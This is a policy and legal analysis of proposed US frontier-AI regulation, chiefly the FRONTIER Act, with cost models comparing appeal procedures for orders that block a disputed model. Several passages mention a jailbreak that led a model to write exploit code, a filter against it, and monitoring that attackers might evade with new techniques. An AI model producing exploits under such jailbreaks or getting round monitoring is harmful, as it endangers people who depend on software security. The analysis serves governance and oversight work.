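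The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give both sides plenty to argue about. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain kinds of autonomous wrongdoing, or escape from human control. The bill sets no numerical threshold for "material", so it is unclear whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a thousand deaths would qualify.

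In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Under the bill, a judge would have had to decide whether that was a defence. The bill counts help with a weapon only if that help is not publicly available, which seems to favour Anthropic. But its separate exception for public information covers only sources other than foundation models, the broad class that includes Fable 5 and its rivals.

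The bill would also change who reports safety problems. In June, Amazon told the government about the Fable 5 jailbreak, according to Masnick on Techdirt, although Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Under the bill, the largest developers would have to retain a licensed outside verifier, which would have to show that it was independent of the industry. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary. It could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be unsafe and it had not flagged the fault, so it would have a reason to refer doubtful cases.

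Trahan's office describes this section as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, the government used export controls instead. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the country now had the power to stop a model but no clear answer on who should decide or on what evidence. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on another bill from the same two sponsors, called it a serious problem that officials could use old powers on a developer without due process. The FRONTIER Act would only partly solve this, because an official could still use export controls by citing another reason, such as foreign espionage.

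The bill has no equivalent power for a danger that is serious but not imminent. It would also stop states from filling much of that gap, because it would bar them from placing new duties on developers about transparency on catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53 and the RAISE Act as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still apply general laws and regulate how people use AI. A developer sued by a state would have a new defence, that the state's claim really imposes one of the barred duties, and courts would have to decide which claims are barred.

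LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before a House committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### What the developers propose

Anthropic's chief executive proposes a broader power in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law he outlines would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

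According to Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, government could block a training run as well as a release, and an agency would hold back models that passed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train, since it would not depend on an imminent risk. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. That would address Anthropic's complaint about the June directive. The length of a dispute would depend more on whether the block applies while the developer contests it, who hears the challenge and how soon, and a bill would have to settle all three.

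Blocking a training run would also be harder to review than blocking a release. The tribunal would have no model to test, so it would have to forecast the new model's abilities from those of its predecessor. Such forecasts have been poor. Cotra's forecast for all of 2026, for example, was out of date by March. A court would probably defer to any forecast that the agency had explained, and a wrongly blocked developer could never prove the forecast wrong because the model would not exist.

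*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a speed limit under which a developer must wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If a statute imposed this wait on every new frontier model, there would be no order against a particular company to appeal, though a developer could still challenge the statute itself or dispute whether its model was advanced enough to be covered. A judge took 65 days to make the first interim ruling in xAI's California case, so the wait would often end before a court ruled.

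A wrongful wait is tolerable because it delays the developer only for a known and limited time, though it could still be expensive. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei on Anthropic's own decision to put off training its next model. He said that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival seeking an injunction against the wait would surely cite that remark as evidence of irreparable harm.

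OpenAI's proposals are weaker on enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the outside evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment. Under Anthropic's June framework, the government could block or reverse one. OpenAI's leaders wrote in November that developers should share limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but according to Parekh, their essay includes no enforcement and no role for government. Developers would seldom need to go to court under such a plan, since nobody could stop them from releasing a model.

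### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would favor established companies. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks argues audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb, but that they do not work for the many small custom models businesses now use.

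A law can partly address this with size thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits only for developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It would require an outside verifier only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Anthropic's June framework also leaves out smaller companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

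Safety advocates reply to Sacks that smaller models can be dangerous too, VandeHei and Allen note, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. This concern conflicts with exempting start-ups, because a threshold high enough to do so would also exempt some of those models. Sacks's objection still has some force near the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used in both the original training and later changes, so a small company that customises a very large downloadable model might have to argue in court that the law does not cover it.

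A leaked Anthropic draft bill is further evidence of self-interest. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden so much state law that passing nothing might have been as good. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter in most areas of AI safety, a position that *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports. Amodei's essay also argues that obeying AI regulations should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm, which a company trying to write itself easy rules would be unlikely to propose.

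Appeals can also favour large companies, since a start-up may not be able to afford a long case. A quick hearing where the government bears the burden of proof would therefore help small companies most.

### Prior restraint

Any law that requires permission before release will face constitutional challenges. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines which of these challenges a licensing system for AI models could survive.

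The most serious constitutional objection to a licensing law is probably that it imposes a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens. US courts are much less willing to allow a prior restraint than a penalty imposed afterwards. Whether a ban on releasing a model is a prior restraint depends partly on whether a model is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people produce with it, but not its weights.

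*Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* was a 1990s case about an encryption program whose author needed an export licence to publish it. The trial judge treated the software as speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished source code, which programmers read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. An AI model's weights look more like object code, since nobody can read them as an argument. But the appeal ruling never became binding, so whether weights count as speech is still an open question.

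Mark and Scher expect a licensing system to survive as an administrative prior restraint even if a court treated a model as speech. They are less confident about a law that classified AI research as secret. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, and it would be hard to meet that test with a warning about what future systems might do.

Courts uphold licensing systems for speech only if they have the right procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to act within a short, fixed time and to go to court itself if it wanted to stop a film. It also required a prompt judicial decision and put the burden of proof on the censor. In *Bernstein*, an export control case, the appeal judges objected that officials could delay a publication indefinitely and that the author had no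 proper access to a court. The government also used export controls against Fable 5.

The FRONTIER Act does fairly well by the *Freedman* standard because its orders expire on fixed dates and the Secretary carries the burden of proof. It falls short because the developer has to start the challenge, and nothing in the summary guarantees a prompt ruling. *Freedman* may never apply if Mark and Scher are right about weights. But adding deadlines for the hearing and the courts would burden the government little and would remove one of a developer's best arguments.

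### Due process, trade secrets and vague terms

The Constitution also requires fair procedure before the government takes away property, which can include a permission a company is legally entitled to. Mark and Scher think due process poses little danger to a licensing system, but they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins.

If a law provides that the agency "shall" approve any model that passes three named tests, a developer whose model passes has a claim to approval and can demand a hearing if the agency refuses. If the law provides that the agency "may" approve a model when it sees fit, the developer probably has no entitlement until it receives the licence. That discretion would reduce the number of hearings, but it would help a developer that complained of censorship, because courts distrust officials who can refuse speech without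 fixed criteria. Named tests are the safer choice for a law that has to survive both demands for hearings and complaints of censorship. A tribunal could also decide quickly whether a model had passed them.

A duty to publish can amount to a taking of a trade secret. According to Sokhansanj, this depends on whether the owner could reasonably have expected confidentiality under the law in force when it developed the information. California's training-data law covers models released since January 2022, years before the law passed, which strengthens xAI's claim. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps them out of the state's public reports. The FRONTIER Act allows similar redactions. A legislature can therefore avoid much of this litigation by applying publication duties only to future models and having developers send sensitive information only to the regulator.

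Even if companies can redact what they publish, they can still argue that a duty to publish compels speech. Courts have generally allowed laws that require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. xAI wants judges to confine that rule to advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that this would endanger ordinary disclosure rules in finance and public health as well as the state AI laws. The Supreme Court recently declined to reconsider the rule in a dispute over cigarette warnings, which suggests that xAI will find it hard to change.

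A law is void for vagueness if a company can't tell what it forbids, and courts are stricter when the penalty is criminal. The FRONTIER Act could be open to this challenge because it would make wilful breach of an emergency order a crime. An order that named the model and the forbidden uses would probably be clear enough. The bill's standard for outside verifiers is vaguer. They must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

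Mark and Scher mainly advise lawmakers to pass a new statute, because the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic and political importance. A licensing system for AI would almost certainly qualify. They also stress specific drafting, which they think will determine whether a policy lasts long enough to reduce the danger. They see the greatest obstacle to licensing as the fact that agencies make rules more slowly than developers make models. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for each of its three main sets of rules. On METR's current trend, models' time horizons would roughly triple in 180 days, before any company had sued.

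### Commitments that no court can test

For now, US government oversight of the most advanced models relies mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown.

A developer that breaks a voluntary promise has broken no rule, so a regulator has no violation to penalise and a court has no decision to review. According to Lotz, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. It could abandon the wait at any time, and nobody could sue to restore it. If a company advertised a promise to customers while secretly ignoring it, a state could try a consumer deception claim. The judge could penalise the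 false statement, but the state would still have to persuade the judge to make the company keep the promise.

Developers also lose, because a company that signs for fear of an export-control order has no order to challenge and no hearing at which to argue that the terms are unreasonable.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can discuss a risk with the provider of a general-purpose model before requesting any measure. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can adopt a decision that makes the offer binding. This spares the provider a long dispute and gives the public a commitment that the company can't quietly drop.

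## Four procedures compared on one disputed AI model

Safety laws differ in whether an order applies while the developer contests it, and in how long the court and the agency may take. A hypothetical case gives a rough idea of how much each difference matters. Every number in it is an assumption, so the useful results are those that hold when the numbers change.

### The case and the formula

Suppose a regulator bars the release of an AI model and the developer goes to court. Let p = 0.5 be the chance that the courts' final ruling upholds the order. For simplicity, assume that ruling upholds the order if the model is dangerous and strikes it down if the model is sound. A dangerous model causes the public 30 units of loss for each month it is available. Blocking a sound model causes the developer and its customers 10 units of loss a month.

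The expected length of the dispute, in months, is

L = c + (q / (1 − q)) × (a + c)

The court takes c months in each round, the agency takes a months to decide again after a remand, and each ruling has a chance q of sending the case back instead of ending it. The first ruling takes c months, and each remand adds a + c months. The chance of at least one remand is q, the chance of at least two is q², and so on. These chances add up to q / (1 − q), which is the average number of remands per case.

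If c is 10, a is 24 and q is 0.4, then on average a case has 0.667 remands and lasts 10 + 0.667 × 34, or 32.7, months. No case lasts exactly that long. Six in ten end after ten months, while 16% go through two or more remands and last at least 78 months.

If an appeal suspends the order, the expected loss from wrongful operation is p × 30 × L. If the order stays in force, the expected loss from wrongful restriction is (1 − p) × 10 × L.

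| Procedure | Court, months per round | Agency, months per remand | Expected length, months | Expected cost, units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order suspended on appeal | 10 | 24 | 32.7 | 490 |
| Order in force throughout | 10 | 24 | 32.7 | 163 |
| In force, with a four-month limit on new decisions | 10 | 4 | 19.3 | 97 |
| In force, with that limit and two-month court review | 2 | 4 | 6 | 30 |

Keeping the order in force saves 327 units, and each of the two time limits then saves another 67. But how much each reform appears to save depends on which ones a legislature adopts first, and keeping the order in force matters much less when disputes are short. If the legislature first shortened the dispute to six months but still let appeals suspend orders, the cost would be 90 units, and keeping the order in force would then save only 60.

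Cutting a month from each court stage also shortens the average case more than cutting a month from each agency stage, because every case goes through court at least once but only some come back to the agency. With q at 0.4, the court cut saves 1.67 months and the agency cut saves 0.67. The agency's limit saves as much as the court's in the table only because it removes 20 months per stage and the court's removes eight.

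Suspending the order leads to a smaller loss than keeping it in force when 30p is less than 10(1 − p), which means that p is below 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25. This threshold is the break-even point of Posner's formula for interim relief, and it does not depend on the length of the case. In the slow system, both defaults lead to a loss of 245 units at p = 0.25. At p = 0.2, the loss is 196 units with suspension and 261 with the order in force.

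A legislature therefore needs a rough idea of how often its regulator will be right. The FAA reversed or dropped about 6% of its emergency orders in the 1990s. That would put p far above 0.25, but the count includes orders that nobody contested. A new AI regulator with little evidence and an old statute could be wrong much more often.

### Results under other assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

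| Changed assumption | Suspended on appeal | In force | In force, four-month limit | In force, both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 163 | 97 | 30 |
| Chance of upholding the order is 0.2 | 196 | 261 | 155 | 48 |
| Court cancels the order during each remand | 490 | 323 | 123 | 57 |
| Time limits raise the chance of a remand to 0.6 | 490 | 163 | 155 | 55 |
| Harm from a dangerous model doubles every year | about 1,450 | 163 | 97 | 30 |
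| Catastrophe is ten times less likely than thought | 137 | 163 | 97 | 30 |
| Developer's loss ends after 12 months | 490 | 54 | 54 | 25 |

The procedure with both time limits is the cheapest in every row. Keeping the order in force loses its advantage in two rows, and the four-month limit makes no difference in one.

If the court cancels the order during each remand, the public goes unprotected for an average of 16 months in the slow system, which adds 160 units. With the four-month limit, that period falls to under three months and adds 27 units. A deadline for the agency therefore makes the judge's choice of remedy matter much less. Cancellation would be the better remedy if the court's ruling lowered p below 0.25. That would be unusual if past remands are a guide, since agencies made major changes in only about 40% of them.

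Hasty review does more damage. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA's approvals of new drugs clustered just before its deadlines and that these drugs later had more safety problems. According to the Harvard Gazette, Carpenter had earlier found that drugs approved just before the deadline were two to three times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons. A rushed agency might also write worse decisions and lose more often in court. The four-month limit is still worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a remand from 40% to about 62%. Adding the two-month limit for courts is worthwhile unless the chance rises to about 74%.

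Rushing can also produce a wrong final ruling. Suppose each wrong ruling does harm for another 24 months, at an average of 20 units a month if half the errors free a dangerous model and half block a sound one. Each wrong ruling then does 480 units of harm, while two-month court review avoids 67 units per case. The faster review would therefore reduce total harm unless it added about 14 wrong rulings per hundred cases. Few approved drugs are ever withdrawn for safety, so even tripling that rate would probably add only a few errors per hundred. But a court with two months might do worse than drug reviewers, who had longer, and nobody has measured how often a rushed panel misjudges an AI model.

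If harm doubles every year, the total harm from suspension roughly triples in the slow system but rises by only a fifth in a six-month dispute. The break-even p falls to about 10%. A single model does not become more capable after release, so this growth would have to come from users finding new ways to misuse it, or from successors that the suspension also frees from restriction.

Harm may also shrink because rivals catch up. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game between attackers and defenders, with estimates from a panel of language models. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent, but the defenders ended up slightly better off. The outcome depended on the gap between the two sides' models. If the harm in the invented case halved each year, the break-even p would rise to about 43%.

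The developer's loss can also stop growing if the model becomes obsolete. If that happens after 12 months, the four-month limit on new decisions does not reduce the loss, because the first court stage alone takes ten months and any remand would end after the model is obsolete. Only faster courts would reduce this developer's loss.

The comparison between suspension and enforcement is least reliable when much of the harm comes from rare disasters, because their probability is hard to estimate. Suppose only 6 of the 30 units are ordinary harm and the other 24 come from a 0.1% monthly chance of a loss of 24,000. If the true chance is 0.01%, the break-even p is 54% and suspension has the lower expected loss. If it is 1%, the break-even p is about 4%.

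Some harm also continues after the final ruling. If the developer publishes the model's weights on the first day of a suspension and dangerous copies circulate for five years, the expected harm is 900 units however quickly the court rules. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) makes the same point about copied weights, but adds that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. If attackers already have a substitute and small defenders do not, the order protects few people and causes more than 10 units of harm a month.

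Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32% with a wider one. Like the rows in the table above, these percentages describe the chosen assumptions and are not probabilities.

Some lawyers reject this kind of calculation altogether. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* calls Posner's attempt to put civil procedure into formulas "an abomination in theory and practice". Eric Brooks (2023) objects that weighing harms lets judges replace the law with their own policy. He notes that judges are often unsure of the law even after a final hearing, yet few people think this allows them to decide by balancing harms. His objection is much weaker against a legislature that uses the arithmetic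 to choose a default, because choosing policy is its job. A legislature also doesn't need to know p for any particular model, only which procedures work tolerably well over a wide range of values of p.

### Who gains from waiting

The formula treats the length of a case as fixed, but the parties can change it. Suppose an appeal suspends the order and the developer earns 10 units a month from the model, whether or not the model is dangerous. If the developer can stretch each court stage by four months with late filings and disputes over documents, the average case grows by 6.7 months. The developer gains 67 units, and the expected cost to the public rises by 100. The developer could rationally spend up to 67 units on lawyers to cause this delay.

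If the order stays in force, the developer wants a quick ruling and the regulator may not care how long the case takes. A regulator that takes 36 months over each remand instead of 24 lengthens the average case by eight months and adds 40 units to the developer's expected loss, without losing anything itself. Bray, in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, argues that an injunction that keeps the court's options open is useful when one party can exploit the slowness of litigation. Deadlines should therefore bind whichever side benefits from the interim rule, covering the developer's filings while the order is suspended and the regulator's decisions while it is in force.

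An order that takes effect immediately also tempts a regulator to act on thin evidence. In June 2026, members of Congress understood the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic to be an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs an export licence, according to Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds test results to the company's first objections. In one case, the reported jailbreak had led Fable 5 to write code that exploited a vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. No court examined this evidence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration said Anthropic had not taken the original warning seriously.

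Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, accepting that it would also block a larger number of harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. A regulator can therefore win concessions with an order that might not survive in court. Customers have less reason than developers to stay on good terms with the regulator. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one customer, a legal-technology firm with Canadian developers, did sue. A statute that lets affected customers challenge orders would make it harder for a weak order to escape review.

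If weak orders lower p to 0.2, keeping them in force causes 65 units more loss than suspending them in the slow system, but only 12 more when both time limits apply. Fast review protects developers against weak orders without leaving dangerous models on the market for years.

### Limited release and monitoring

The court or regulator may be able to allow a limited release instead of a full ban or a full release. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to organisations named in an annex to its letter. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien,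 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this should not become the "long-term default".

At p = 0.5, limited release beats a full ban if the share of a sound model's value it restores is more than three times the share of a dangerous model's harm it lets through. If vetted customers account for half the value and a tenth of the harm, the expected loss is 4 units a month, compared with 5 for a full ban and 15 for suspension. With those shares, limited release has the lowest expected loss of the three for any p between about 16% and 62%, so it suits a judge who can't yet tell who will win.

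Vetted users may also include people who repair software before attackers can exploit it. Commey gives a formula for the chance that chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers get an equivalent model and before the model's public release:

chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the head start in years. Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, so defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year. A six-month head start then succeeds 60% of the time, and a 33-month one 72%. Most of the protection comes early, so limited release does not justify letting a case drag on. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, even a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

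The list is the weak point because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", so companies cannot know whether they will keep their access. A court could require officials to publish their criteria and give a reason for each refusal, so that they could not reward friendly firms.

Monitoring can be used instead when the model has too many ordinary users to vet. Anthropic already kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and said that this hurt customer goodwill. If monitoring a sound model causes a loss of 2 units a month, it is better than a full ban at p = 0.5 only if it prevents at least 73% of a dangerous model's harm. Blocking 99% of attempts that use one known technique does not show that monitoring would reach 73%, because attackers can look for another technique.

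Conditions should also state what ends them. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Oren Perez (2026) surveyed forty instruments that deal with stopping AI systems. He found binding requirements in only seven, and none fully explained when a halted system may resume. Anthropic's models came back in stages after the company produced new test results, but no published rule required those stages. A judge could write similar stages into an interim order, with a test for each.

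### Making the loser pay

Payments can give a party a reason to use what it knows about the model. Suppose a developer that wants the restriction suspended must post a bond to cover the harm to the public, and must pay 30 units for each month the model runs if it loses. It earns 10 units a month, so asking for the suspension is worthwhile if it puts p below one-third. If it must also hand over its earnings when it loses, it would owe 40 units a month, and the break-even point falls to one-quarter, the same as for society as a whole.

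*Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine* (Brooks and Schwartz, 2005) would instead make the party seeking the restriction pay. That party gets its injunction but reimburses the cost of complying if it loses. The paper reasons that a party whose legal right is uncertain counts the whole benefit of its conduct but discounts the harm to others by the chance that it is in the right. In the invented case, the regulator would pay 10 units a month for a wrongful restriction. If it valued the public's safety at the full 30 units, it would issue an order only when p was above 25%. A reply, *Preliminary Injunction* (2007), argues that judges should keep weighing the strength of the case and the irreparable harm on each side, rather than grant an injunction to anyone who has some claim and posts a bond.

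For AI, bonds work best for moderate, measurable harm. No developer could cover a loss of 24,000 units, and a victim may never learn which model an attacker used. Start-ups would also struggle to post a bond. A bond of 40 units a month would total about 1,300 units over the average slow case, but 240 over a six-month one. Payments by a regulator come from taxpayers, so they may not make officials much more careful.

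### Orders that cover successor models

If an order names only one model, the developer can replace that model. Suppose the developer releases a successor with the same fault every five months, and the agency needs two months to issue each new order. A dangerous model is then unrestricted for two months out of every five. The expected loss rises from 5 units a month to 9, or from 163 to 294 over the average slow case. In a six-month dispute, the developer would have time for only one replacement.

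An order that covers every future model avoids this, but it would also hold back successors in which the developer had fixed the fault. A retest can distinguish these from successors that are still dangerous. If each successor must wait two weeks for a test of the behaviour that led to the order, a sound one loses 5 units. Without the wait, a dangerous one does 60 units of harm before the agency can stop it. The wait is worthwhile when the chance that the successor is dangerous is above about 8%, provided the test is reliable.

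The order must also define which models count as successors. A definition based on descent, such as any model made by further training the barred one, is easy to evade by training a new model from scratch. A definition based on capability would also cover models that are equally capable but have better safeguards. A definition based on behaviour, such as any model from the same developer that gives working instructions for a named attack, matches the danger most closely and can be tested directly. It could miss a different fault in the new model, for which the regulator would need new evidence and a new order. It also would not cover versions trained by other people who had downloaded the weights.

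The agency's four-month limit saved nothing when the developer's loss ended with its model. If the order also holds back successor models, the loss lasts as long as the dispute, and the limit again saves 67 units. A regulator that wants the wider order should therefore have to accept the time limit too.
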